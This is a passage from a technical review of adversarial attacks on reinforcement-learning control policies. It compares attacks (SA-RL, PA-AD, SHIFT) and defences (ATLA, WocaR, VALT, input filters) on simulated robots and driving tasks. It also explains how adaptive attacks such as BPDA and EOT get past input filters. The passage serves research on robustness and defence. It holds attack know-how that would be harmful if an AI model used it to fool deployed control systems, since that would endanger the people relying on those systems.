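The 2020 work on observation attacks had shown that finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this result into an attack that later papers call SA-RL. Against a walker, it works like this:

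1. The attacker, a neural network, receives the 17 true readings s and outputs 17 changes Δ.
2. The program clips each change to the range from −ε to ε.
3. The victim chooses its action from the false readings s + Δ.
4. The attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so a step that earns the victim 4 costs the attacker 4.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker. The victim stays the same.

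The attacker needs no access to the victim's weights, so this is a black-box attack. The attacker learns from whole episodes, so it can plan several steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the attack because a neural network may fail to find the true worst case.

They compared SA-RL with robust Sarsa (RS), the strongest heuristic attack of 2020. Against undefended PPO, RS stopped the ant and the half-cheetah, leaving them with returns of 268 and 489. SA-RL made them run backwards, which reduced their returns to −872 and −660.

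### PA-AD: choosing an action, then finding the observation

SA-RL's task gets harder as the number of readings grows. The ant has 111 readings, so the attacker must choose 111 numbers at every step, although the victim's action has only eight. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, pointed out that a false observation does harm only through the action it causes. Their attack, PA-AD, has two parts:

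- The director is a trained policy. It receives the true state and names a target action â, which is eight torques for the ant.
- The actor is a gradient search with no training of its own, unlike the actor in DDPG. It looks within the budget for the false observation s̃ that minimises ‖π(s̃) − â‖, the distance between the victim's action and the target.

The victim acts on s̃, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

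Suppose a walker's policy would set one knee torque to 0.4, and false observations within the budget can move that torque anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. If the director outputs −1, the actor finds an observation that produces 0.1. The director only has to learn which outputs make the walker fall, because the actor works out how to falsify the observations.

The actor's search needs the victim's weights, so PA-AD is a white-box attack. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director produces the most damaging observation attack possible, but the proof assumes a finite problem and an actor that solves its search exactly. The victims in their walking tests were PPO policies that ran deterministically, so these results don't show how the attack affects policies that sample their actions.

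### ATLA: training against a learned attacker

Zhang and colleagues also used their attacker for defence. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), PPO first updates the policy on a batch of experience collected while a fixed attacker falsifies the policy's observations. The policy then stays fixed while the attacker trains on its own batch. These two steps alternate until training ends, which roughly doubles the amount of simulation.

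The strongest version of ATLA adds the SA-PPO penalty on changes in the action distribution and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which remembers past observations. Memory can help because a false reading may look plausible on its own but fit badly with the readings before it. On the ant task, ATLA alone had a worst-attack return of 33. It reached 716 with memory and 3,765 with both memory and the penalty, while SA-PPO alone reached 2,511. The penalty therefore accounted for much of the improvement on this task.

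Five months later, PA-AD broke these policies too. Sun and colleagues also built a defence, PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the policy and training a PA-AD attacker. Each cell below gives the lowest return under the earlier attacks, then the return under PA-AD. "ATLA-PPO" is the version with memory and the penalty.

| Task (ε) | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
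| Hopper (0.075) | 636 → 160 | 1076 → 856 | 1772 → 1232 | 1529 → 2521 |
| Walker (0.05) | 1086 → 804 | 2908 → 1042 | 3239 → 1224 | 3450 → 2248 |
| Half-cheetah (0.15) | −660 → −356 | 3028 → 2512 | 4806 → 2576 | 4872 → 3840 |
| Ant (0.15) | −872 → −2580 | 2511 → −1296 | 3765 → 220 | 3694 → 2986 |

The ATLA ant's return under attack fell from 3,765 to 220 within the same budget. Its clean return is identical in the two papers, so presumably the trained policy was the same and only the attack had improved.

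The PA-ATLA hopper earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack used in its training, but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Training against one attacker may make a policy more robust to that attacker than to others.

### WocaR: a worst-case critic without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, wanted ATLA's foresight without its extra simulation. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), trains an additional critic to estimate the policy's return under the worst observation attack. OA-PPO's additional critic does a similar job for action attacks. One update of the WocaR critic works as follows:

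1. Take a recorded step that ends in state s′.
2. Use convex relaxation to calculate a lower and an upper bound on each torque for all false observations of s′ within the budget.
3. Search between these bounds for the action with the lowest estimated value.
4. Move the critic's estimate towards r + γ times that value.

The bounds can include actions that no false observation would cause. For example, an attacker may be able to raise either of two torques but not both together, while separate bounds for each torque allow both to be raised. Any resulting error makes the critic's target too pessimistic.

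Training then favours actions that score well under both this critic and the ordinary one. A penalty like SA-PPO's also keeps the policy smooth, and it carries more weight in states where the choice of action matters most.

Liang and colleagues reported state-of-the-art robustness. On the walker, WocaR's return under the strongest attack was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, and WocaR used about half the training samples. A 20% gain on the 2,248 in the table above would give about 2,700. The WocaR walker lowered its body, while the PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues took as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker.

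### VALT: using SAC's own critic as the attacker's

ATLA is a poor fit for SAC, which changes its policy after nearly every step, so an attacker trained against the current policy is soon out of date. Nakanishi and colleagues' method, virtual alternative training (VALT), avoids training an attacker in the simulator.

It relies on a symmetry between the two players. The attacker's reward is always the negative of the victim's, so its value is the negative of the victim's value. A Q critic that correctly estimates the victim's return under attack therefore also tells the attacker which false observation does most harm. Apart from SAC's entropy bonus and a term that restrains the attacker, the critic's target is

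r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(·|s̃′) and s̃′ drawn from the attacker

VALT has two versions, which differ in how they choose the false observation s̃′:

- VALT-EPS uses the worst observation that two PGD steps find, with probability κ, and a random observation within the budget otherwise. During training, κ rises from 0 to 1.
- VALT-SOFT trains a small attacker network on stored states. It aims to make each false observation more likely the lower its value V, in proportion to exp(−V/α).

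With α = 8, the setting for the half-cheetah, the attacker is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose one observation as another whose value is 8 higher. A smaller α would make the attacker choose the worst observations more often.

The policy update also uses false observations, which proved essential. Without them in this update, the clean return on the ant fell to 3 for VALT-EPS and 993 for VALT-SOFT. Combining WocaR's critic with SAC also failed on all four tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest the same cause, that the critic accounts for attacks but the policy is never trained against them.

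### The 2025 test

The test used the same four tasks and budgets as the table above. For each method, Nakanishi and colleagues trained policies from eight seeds, selected the median one and tested it for 20 episodes under every attack. The heuristic attacks were random noise, maximal action difference (MAD), RS and a critic attack, which lowers V for PPO and Q for SAC. The learned attackers were SA-RL and PA-AD, each trained once with PPO and once with SAC as the attacker's learning algorithm.

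In this test, Robust-PPO is PPO with the SA-PPO penalty and an LSTM, which the 2020 version did not have. Robust-SAC is SAC with the same kind of penalty. Each cell gives the clean return, then the worst-attack return. The last column for each learner shows the defended version with the highest worst-attack return.

| Task | PPO | Robust-PPO | Best-defended PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3018 → 871 | 3617 → 1528 | 3484 → 1806 (ATLA) |
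| Walker | 3895 → 540 | 4323 → 281 | 4579 → 3791 (WocaR) |
| Half-cheetah | 5917 → −128 | 5613 → 2839 | 5082 → 3504 (ATLA) |
| Ant | 5628 → −404 | 5543 → 3196 | 5543 → 3196 (Robust-PPO) |

| Task | SAC | Robust-SAC | Best-defended SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3199 → 2979 | 3237 → 2947 | 3297 → 3212 (VALT-EPS) |
| Walker | 5866 → 337 | 5840 → 5180 | 5840 → 5180 (Robust-SAC) |
| Half-cheetah | 10985 → −51 | 6350 → 2026 | 6027 → 4647 (VALT-EPS) |
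| Ant | 6583 → −1953 | 6790 → 68 | 6719 → 2757 (VALT-SOFT) |

Without a defence, both learners lose at least 86% of their return on the walker, the half-cheetah and the ant. On the hopper, plain SAC keeps 93% and plain PPO keeps 29%. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute SAC's strength on the hopper and the walker to its entropy bonus, which earlier theory links to robustness against changed dynamics and rewards. Plain SAC's result on the walker contradicts this, since its return falls to 337.

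The hopper result may also depend on SAC's entropy target. SAC adjusts its entropy bonus during training to keep the policy's randomness near this target. For the hopper alone, the researchers raised the target from −3 to 0.2 because training was unstable, so the hopper policy had to succeed with noisier actions than the usual setting requires. They didn't test how much this change contributed to robustness.

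Defended SAC has a higher worst-attack return than defended PPO on three of the four tasks, and it used less simulation. The SAC defences in the table trained for 0.5 to 3 million steps, and the PPO defences for 2 to 10 million. However, VALT takes more computing time than plain SAC, at about 30 hours compared with 12.8 for training on the ant.

These gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. The permitted shift in each reading depends on how the victim rescales its readings, so a faster half-cheetah, whose speed readings vary more, may face larger physical errors at the same ε. The SAC defences also had a tuning advantage. Nakanishi and colleagues trained most of them with and without the smoothing penalty and put the more robust version in the main table. For VALT-SOFT on the hopper, the two versions had worst-attack returns of 2,986 and 650. The PPO defences, by contrast, mostly ran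 with their original authors' settings.

### The attacker's algorithm can reverse the ranking

On the walker, Robust-PPO's return fell from 4,323 without an attack to 4,101 under an SA-RL attacker trained with PPO. An attacker trained with SAC reduced it to 293, with the same victim, budget and type of attack.

The standard deviation of 900 around that mean of 293 suggests that nearly every episode failed. For example, nineteen episodes near 90 and one above 4,000 would produce almost the same figures.

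A tester who had trained attackers only with PPO, as the papers on ATLA and PA-AD did, would have ranked Robust-PPO first among the five PPO methods. With the SAC-trained attackers included, it comes last, behind plain PPO:

| Method, on the walker | Lowest return without SAC-trained attackers | Lowest return with all attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-PPO | 3967 | 281 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3791 | 3791 |
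| ATLA-PPO | 3284 | 2359 |
| PPO | 1961 | 540 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 1765 | 1625 |

Training more PPO attackers might not have revealed the weakness. Nakanishi and colleagues trained about 70 PPO attackers with different seeds and settings against each victim and reported the most harmful one. They trained only four SAC attackers of each type.

Across ten methods and four tasks, however, SA-RL did more harm with PPO in 23 cases and with SAC in 17. PPO was stronger in 16 of the 20 cases on the hopper and the ant. On the ant, for example, ATLA-PPO scored 5,247 against the SAC-trained attacker and 2,726 against the PPO-trained one. Careful testing needs both algorithms, because nobody can tell in advance which one will find a given victim's weakness.

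### WocaR in the retest

The retest supports WocaR's original claim about the walker. WocaR's worst-attack return was 2.3 times PA-ATLA's (3,791 compared with 1,625), a much larger lead than the 20% Liang and colleagues had reported. WocaR also trained for only two million steps, compared with PA-ATLA's ten million.

WocaR failed on the ant task. Its clean return was 5,501, and no heuristic attack brought it below 4,496, which would normally look like good robustness. But SA-RL trained with PPO lowered the return to 1,526, PA-AD trained with PPO to 896, and PA-AD trained with SAC to −637. Plain PPO's lowest return on the same task was −404, so this WocaR policy did worse under attack than an undefended one.

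Nakanishi and colleagues do not explain why WocaR failed. It was at a disadvantage because it ran without the LSTM memory that Robust-PPO had. They think this memory is probably why Robust-PPO did better in their test than in earlier ones. WocaR may do better on the ant with an LSTM, or the single policy they tested may have been worse than usual by chance.

### How certain is the result on the ant?

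Nakanishi and colleagues write that both versions of VALT are exceptionally robust, particularly on the half-cheetah and the ant. Their table supports this for the half-cheetah. On the ant, however, Robust-PPO has the highest worst-attack return, at 3,196 (standard deviation 83), compared with 2,757 (standard deviation 1,297) for VALT-SOFT.

These standard deviations describe the spread over 20 episodes, so the standard errors of the two averages are

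83 / √20 = 19 and 1297 / √20 = 290

The difference between the averages is 439, with a standard error of √(19² + 290²) = 291. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either way, runs from −143 to 1,021. The interval includes zero, so 20 episodes are too few to show that Robust-PPO has the higher average, let alone that VALT-SOFT does.

The same calculation for the best-defended policy of each learner gives clear differences on the other three tasks:

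| Task | PPO-based | SAC-based | SAC minus PPO | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1806 ± 665 | 3212 ± 4 | 1406 | 149 |
| Walker | 3791 ± 1045 | 5180 ± 808 | 1389 | 295 |
| Half-cheetah | 3504 ± 720 | 4647 ± 180 | 1143 | 166 |
| Ant | 3196 ± 83 | 2757 ± 1297 | −439 | 291 |

The standard errors are based on one trained policy per method, so they leave out differences between training seeds. Suppose that policies from different seeds typically differ from their method's average by 500, and that each tested policy is a random draw. The standard error of the gap on the ant would then be √(291² + 500² + 500²) = 765, which is larger than the gap itself, 439. The other three gaps would fall to about two standard errors or less.

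Choosing the median policy makes an outlier less likely to be selected, but it hides failed runs. In a later experiment on the ant, Nakanishi and colleagues report that two of eight training runs typically end in a poor policy. Using a stronger attacker during VALT-SOFT's training raised this to three of eight. When they instead strengthened the attacker gradually, all eight runs learned well, and the median policy's worst-attack return was 3,022. That is still below Robust-PPO's score, although the gap is well within the variation between episodes.

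Zhang and colleagues handled seeds more thoroughly in 2021. They trained 21 policies for each method, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness. In the 2025 test, the researchers appear to have chosen the median policy first and attacked only that one.

Robust-PPO's ant earned close to 3,200 in nearly every episode under its worst attack, while VALT-SOFT's returns varied widely around a similar average. An operator who needs to avoid very bad episodes would prefer the Robust-PPO policy even if the two averages were equal.

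### Attacks through SAC's Q critic

VALT-SOFT's lowest return on the ant came under the critic attack on Q, which was not used on PPO. Without that attack, its lowest return would have been 3,088, under RS, and it would have trailed Robust-PPO by 108 instead of 439.

SAC is more exposed to the critic attack because its training leaves behind a Q critic, which estimates how much harm a wrong action does in the true state. Against PPO, the attacker has only the less suitable V critic, as in the 2020 tests. The table gives the share of the clean return that undefended policies kept:

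| Task | PPO, attack on V | SAC, attack on Q | PPO, RS | SAC, RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 118% | 103% | 45% | 104% |
| Walker | 99% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| Half-cheetah | 58% | 31% | 75% | 38% |
| Ant | 68% | 0% | 35% | −2% |

PPO looks more robust than SAC on every task under the critic attack. RS gives a fairer comparison because it does not use the leftover critic. Under RS, SAC does better than PPO on the hopper and the gap on the walker narrows to eight points, but SAC still keeps a much smaller share of its reward than PPO on the half-cheetah and the ant. The leftover critic therefore explains only part of SAC's losses.

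VALT may increase this exposure because it trains the critic to anticipate future attacks, so an attacker who uses that critic can plan many steps ahead without training anything. Nakanishi and colleagues tested this on the ant by removing the false observations from the critic's training but keeping them in the policy's. The return under the critic attack rose from 1,487 to 3,462 for VALT-EPS, which fits this explanation, but fell from 2,757 to 1,902 for VALT-SOFT. In both cases, SA-RL trained with PPO became the most harmful attack, and the return under the most harmful attack was lower than before the change.

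A trained SAC policy does not use its critic to act, so an operator can delete the critic or keep it secret. The attacker then has to train a new critic from the victim's behaviour, as RS does, or train a full attacker.

TD3 also finishes training with two Q critics, so a TD3 policy probably has the same weakness. Nakanishi and colleagues did not test TD3 but name it as future work. Comparing TD3 with SAC under these attackers would come closer to isolating the effect of determinism than comparing PPO with SAC, provided SAC was run with both mean and sampled actions. The 2025 results give only one figure per attack and do not separate mean from sampled actions.

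## The RoAd-RL test of input filters

All the defences tested so far change how the policy is trained. An input filter instead changes each observation before the policy acts on it, and leaves the trained policy as it is. In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues used their software library RoAd-RL to test such filters on DQN, PPO and SAC policies, but not on TD3, which is deterministic. DQN is also deterministic, but it chooses from a short list of actions, so its results are a poor guide to TD3's.

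### Six filters

At each step the attack changes the observation, the filter processes the result, and the fixed policy acts on the filter's output. The results table covers six filters:

| Filter | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| Temporal smoothing | the average of the last three observations |
| Median smoothing | the median of each reading over the last five observations |
| Gaussian noise | the observation plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 |
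| Feature squeezing | the observation rounded to 4 bits, which allows 16 levels per reading |
| Outlier clipping | the observation, with unusual readings pulled back to within four median absolute deviations |
| Adversarial detector | the last observation that looked clean, whenever the current one looks suspicious |

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of recent readings from their median.

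Temporal smoothing works best against an attack that keeps changing direction. False shifts of +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 average 0.017, while three shifts of +0.05 still average 0.05. Smoothing also delays a steadily rising reading by one step, and the median filter delays it by two.

### Tasks, attacks and budgets

The policy lands a small spacecraft using eight readings in LunarLander, and drives a car through traffic using 25 in Highway. Mohan and colleagues attacked the policies with FGSM, ten steps of PGD, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration. Each combination of policy, attack and filter ran for 600 episodes, with 40 episodes for each of three seeds at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

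The three seeds set the starting conditions of the test episodes. Each learner has only one trained policy per task, so the results do not measure how much policies vary between training runs. The table also has no error margins.

The paper reports 192 combinations: six policies, four attack conditions (three attacks and none) and eight filter options. But it lists only seven options, the six filters above and no filter, which would make 168 combinations. The eighth is probably NormalizeClip, a filter in the library that maps observations to the range from −1 to 1. The stated total of 115,200 episodes fits 192 combinations, so the researchers presumably tested this filter and left it out of the table. The table also omits every run without an attack, which would show most directly how much each filter reduces a policy's performance.

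SAC's scores cannot be compared directly with DQN's because the attacks on them had different limits. The budget ε limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change for policies with discrete actions, such as DQN, and the ℓ2 norm for policies with continuous actions, such as SAC. At ε = 0.05, an attacker can shift all eight of DQN's LunarLander readings by 0.05 each. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over SAC's readings, each can shift by only 0.018 on LunarLander, or 0.01 on Highway. The printed formula for FGSM fits only the ℓ∞ norm, so it is unclear how the attack worked on SAC.

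### Smoothing helps on one task and halves the score on the other

The scores are normalised AUC-ε, where 1 means that the return averaged over the budgets equals the clean return. The clean return appears to be measured without a filter, in which case the scores include any loss of return that the filter itself causes.

| Task, learner, attack | No filter | Smoothing | Median | Clipping | Detector | Noise | Squeezing |
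|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.794 | −0.453 | −2.018 | 0.728 | 0.547 |
| LunarLander, DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.847 | −0.467 | −2.019 | 0.804 | 0.429 |
| LunarLander, SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.968 | −0.862 | −0.633 | 0.827 | 0.387 |
| LunarLander, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.656 | −0.846 | −0.634 | 0.556 | 0.346 |
| Highway, DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.933 |
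| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.911 |
| Highway, SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.318 | 0.153 | 1.001 | 0.987 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.302 | 0.170 | 1.003 | 0.979 |

The best result for a filter is with SAC on LunarLander under PGD, where smoothing raises the score from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of what the attack removed. On Highway under FGSM, the same filter lowers SAC's score from 1.002 to 0.541.

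Leaving PPO aside, temporal smoothing raised the score in six of the twelve pairings of a policy with an attack and lowered it in the other six. Only one gain exceeds 0.04, and the average change is a loss of 0.10. These results don't support the claim in Mohan and colleagues' abstract that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance". Their narrower claim in the body of the paper, that smoothing is the most reliable defence on LunarLander, fits the table better.

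Smoothing probably harms SAC on Highway because of the delay, although the benchmark does not test this. DQN chooses between general instructions such as "change lane" and "go faster", and a slightly outdated observation will often lead to the same choice. SAC has continuous controls, so late information can cause a slightly wrong adjustment at every step.

### Filters that do more harm than the attack

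No attack lowered the Highway SAC policy's score when it ran without a filter. With smoothing, its scores were almost the same under all three attacks (0.541, 0.530 and 0.547), so the filter must have caused nearly all of the loss. The same reasoning applies to the detector on LunarLander, where DQN scored between −2.03 and −2.02 under every attack. If DQN's clean return was close to its best training score of 273.4, a score of −2.02 corresponds to an average return of about −550.

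Outlier clipping and the detector both compare each observation with recent ones, but a landing spacecraft produces sudden changes even without an attacker. The detector could also make its own errors worse. When it replaces a genuine observation with an old one, the policy acts on out-of-date information, the spacecraft's state moves further from the old readings, and the next genuine observation looks more suspicious. Mohan and colleagues blame distorted observations in general and do not test a specific mechanism.

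A simpler problem with feature squeezing is that rounding can shift a reading by more than the attacker's largest budget. If the reading runs from −1 to 1, 16 levels are 0.133 apart, so the shift can be as large as 0.067.

On LunarLander, Gaussian noise lowered the scores of DQN and SAC under every attack. For SAC under FGSM, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.827, although the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.028, about half the attacker's largest budget. Random noise should do less harm than a deliberate attack of similar size. Either FGSM was a very poor attack on this policy, or the difference between the two scores is partly due to chance.

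PGD may also have been weaker than expected. Its default step is a tenth of the budget and it takes ten steps, so without a random start, a reading reaches the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. This could explain why FGSM harmed DQN more than PGD did on both tasks. Mohan and colleagues suggest instead that one gradient step is enough to change DQN's choice of action.

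The apparent safety of the Highway policies also depends on the attack. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) also trained DQN on Highway in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, where FGSM cut the mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87. The paper doesn't report the attack budget ε, but a larger ε would explain why FGSM did so much more damage than in RoAd-RL.

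The 2025 test used three filters: random noise, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs the observation) and principal component analysis, which keeps only the main patterns of variation. Each filter alone raised the reward to between 6.57 and 7.15, while averaging their outputs raised it to 18.38. The collision rate fell from 0.50 under attack to about 0.25 with single filters and 0.09 with the average. On an easier merging task, the average recovered almost all of the lost reward, reaching 11.49 compared with 11.93 before the attack.

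Averaging helps if the filters make different errors that partly cancel. But the noise filter leaves the whole attack in its output, so it passes a third of the attack into the average, and the experiments do not show why averaging more than doubles the reward of the best single filter. The results also omit the reward with the filters running and no attack, so it is unclear whether this defence lowers reward in that case, as the filters in RoAd-RL do.

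### Two PPO results with little information

On LunarLander, PPO without a filter scored 1.282 under FGSM, 1.428 under PGD and 1.471 under JSMA, meaning that its return was higher under attack than when it was not attacked. The policy was poorly trained, with a best average reward over 200 training episodes of 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Scores are divided by the clean return, so a small clean return exaggerates every change.

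PPO's clean return in the test was probably much smaller than 122.5. With outlier clipping, PPO scored about −16.6, which multiplied by 122.5 gives an average return of roughly −2,000. The same calculation for SAC gives about −250. If clipping also left PPO at −250, its clean return was only about 15.

On Highway, PPO scored 1.000 in all 21 cells of the table, including those for the two filters that severely reduced SAC's score. A score rounds to 1.000 only if the average return is within 0.05% of the clean return, which is about 0.014 points if the clean return was near the policy's best training score of 28.1. An attack that failed because its gradients were zero would not explain this, since rounding or averaging the observations changes them even without an attack.

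One possibility is that the policy ignores its observations, for instance by always choosing the same action. It would then be robust only in the way that a walker that never applies torque is robust. Another is a software error that kept the filters and attacks from reaching the policy. A few further measurements would settle the matter:

- how often the policy chose each action
- the share of steps on which an attack or a filter changed the action
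- the size of the change in the observation that the policy actually received
- the return when the policy receives a blank or random observation
- the unscaled return and collision rate at each budget

If the observations change but the actions never do, the policy does not respond to its inputs. If the observations never change either, the fault is in the test.

### The attacker does not know about the filter

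RoAd-RL gives each attack the current observation, the policy and a few settings such as ε, but not the filter. FGSM and PGD therefore use only the policy's gradient and choose the observation that would do the most harm if the policy received it unchanged. The filter then alters that observation before it reaches the policy. The test measures protection against an attacker who has full access to the policy but does not know that the filter exists.

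An adaptive attacker would plan for the filter. Against temporal smoothing, the obvious method is to push a reading in the same direction for several steps, so that the average shifts by the full amount. Some filters are harder to plan for because they make the gradient unreliable, but attackers of image classifiers have two standard ways around this. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker computes gradients as if the filter left its input unchanged, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Against a random filter, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

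In *DRIFT* (2025), the two methods together reduced the accuracy of four image classifiers protected by JPEG compression from between 45% and 81% without an attack to 0%. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), BPDA works well against simple filters such as local averaging because their output stays close to their input, so the attacker loses little by treating them as if they changed nothing. BPDA is much less effective against filters based on diffusion models, which rebuild the input by removing noise in stages and alter even clean images noticeably.

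Most of the RoAd-RL filters are the simple type. Smoothing would probably protect SAC less against an adaptive attacker than the 0.752 on LunarLander suggests, but this is a guess based on image classification and still needs to be tested.

### TD3 and PPO behind a detector and a denoiser

An earlier study did test adaptive attacks, and on both TD3 and PPO. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, left the trained policies unchanged and added two networks with memory. Each compresses the recent observations into a few random variables and then reconstructs them:

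1. The detector learns to reproduce observations from ordinary episodes. It raises an alarm if any reading in its reconstruction differs from the observation by more than a threshold.
2. The denoiser learns to recover the true observation from a false one. Its output replaces the observation only after an alarm.

The training data came from 10,000 ordinary episodes for the smaller robots and 20,000 for the ant and the humanoid. To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues altered these recordings with two heuristic attacks, MAD and one that uses a Q critic, so they did not need to run the policies under attack to collect data. The tests added a learned attacker and an attack that plans a harmful sequence of actions and then searches for observations that would cause the policy to take them. All four attacks acted only when a critic's estimate indicated that the policy was in a weak position.

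When there was no attack, the policies with the filter kept between 91% and 100% of their return, because the detector correctly passed at least 95% of clean observations. The table gives the lowest return over the four attacks. The last column also includes the adaptive versions of these attacks, with returns calculated here from the published percentage changes.

| Task (ε) | Learner | Filter, no attack | No filter, worst attack | Filter, worst unaware attack | Filter, worst of all attacks |
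|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | TD3 | 3506 | 267 | 2219 | 2219 |
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3201 | 217 | 2615 | about 2200 |
| Walker (0.1) | TD3 | 4712 | 187 | 4005 | 4005 |
| Walker (0.1) | PPO | 3980 | −38 | 1393 | about 1170 |
| Half-cheetah (0.15) | TD3 | 8935 | 1017 | 8174 | about 7690 |
| Half-cheetah (0.15) | PPO | 7634 | 274 | 3765 | 3765 |
| Ant (0.15) | TD3 | 5804 | −893 | 2137 | about 1770 |
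| Ant (0.15) | PPO | 5538 | −351 | 1042 | 1042 |
| Humanoid (0.15) | TD3 | 5438 | 420 | 4042 | 4042 |
| Humanoid (0.15) | PPO | 4429 | 396 | 1695 | 1695 |

Without the filter, both learners lose nearly all their return. With it, TD3 has the higher return under the worst unaware attack, and keeps a larger share of its clean return, on every body except the hopper. The adaptive attacks bring the two learners' returns about level on the hopper. TD3's lead on the other four bodies is weak evidence about the effect of determinism, because the setups also differed in other ways. The TD3 policies came from a public collection, while Xiong and colleagues trained the PPO policies themselves. The Q critic attack could use TD3's own critic but needed a newly trained one for PPO. Each policy also had its own detector and denoiser, which may have differed in quality.

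The adaptive attacker targets the denoiser and the policy as one combined network and also tries to avoid an alarm. The largest loss was 28%, for TD3 on the ant under the MAD attack. But in 23 of the 40 tests, the return was higher than under the unaware attack, by as much as 63% for TD3 on the hopper. An attacker who knows about the filter can still use the unaware attack, so the true worst case must be at least as harmful. The higher returns therefore mean that the adaptive attacks often failed to find the most harmful observations.

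Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the filter's randomness and to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector at once. The description of the attack doesn't mention averaging over random draws, so EOT might have overcome the randomness. The difficulty of fooling both may come partly from the attack's objective, which the paper defines in two ways. In the main text, the attacker makes the detector's reconstruction match the false observation, which would prevent an alarm. In the appendix, the attacker pushes the reconstruction away from the true observation, which would not necessarily prevent one.

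The learned attacker is less affected by these problems because it trains against the policy and filter together and needs no gradient through either. It changed returns by between −16% and +17%, which is the better evidence that the filter has some strength. However, one training run can miss a weakness that another attacker finds, as the 2025 comparison of PPO and SAC showed.

### Filter-aware tests since 2021

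Adaptive attacks on noise filters also had mixed results. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes attacks on policies that receive noisy observations in both training and use, including deterministic DDPG policies. The attacker averaged the critic's estimate over 128 noise draws, but the attack did not appear to succeed. One suggested reason is that a smoothed policy acts on a single draw that the attacker cannot predict, whereas a smoothed classifier averages its output over many draws.

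*Breaking the Barrier* (2024) reports that ordinary PGD also barely lowers the reward of noise-smoothed DQN policies, but that an attack that adds the same kind of noise during its search is much more effective. A good score under ordinary PGD is therefore little evidence that a noise filter works. Unlike both of these defences, RoAd-RL's noise filter was applied to policies trained without noise, which may be another reason why it lowered their scores.

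The strongest recent results concern policies that act on images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, assume the attacker has access to the policy and every defence. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a plausible but false scene, such as a crossing without its pedestrians. Such a scene contains few unusual patterns for a filter to remove.

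The main tests used DQN with two diffusion-based filters, DMBP and DP-DQN. DP-DQN also trains a cautious policy. The table shows the returns when SHIFT attacks every step, first for the version of SHIFT that follows the true history and then for the version that builds an imaginary history.

| Task | DQN, no attack | DMBP | DP-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0, −20.6 | −20.6, −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0, 19.2 | 21.8, 10.6 |
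| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 20.8, 6.2 | 18.8, 4.8 |

On Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 15/255. SHIFT is not limited by such a budget, so the comparison shows what a different kind of attacker can do but gives little evidence about how filters perform under a small ε. SHIFT uses the policy, its critic and the attacker's own test of realism to guide the attack, but the described method does not compute gradients through the victim's filter. An attack that did might do more harm.

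Some researchers call attacks "adaptive" when they use only knowledge of the policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, put a diffusion-based filter in front of traffic-signal controllers and tested it with random noise and with two "adaptive" attacks that can query the controller. Travel time fell by an average of 6.77% across seven simulated road networks. As described, the attacks target the controller's actions and value estimates and do not account for the filter. One also evaluates the critic in the false state instead of the true one, a mistake that Zhang and colleagues corrected in 2020.

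## Shared benchmarks from RRLS to RobustRLlib

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the tasks, attacks and baselines for their own study. A shared benchmark fixes the tasks, disturbances and scoring so that new methods can be tested under the same conditions. It may still let researchers choose the training time, tuning and base learner. RoAd-RL is a shared benchmark for input filters. RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib compare training methods, and most of their tests use noise or altered physics, with few deliberate attacks.

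### Attacks and environmental shifts

An environmental shift is a change in conditions that does not depend on the policy, such as a heavier torso, a slippery floor or a noisy sensor. An attacker instead picks each change to lower the return of a particular policy.

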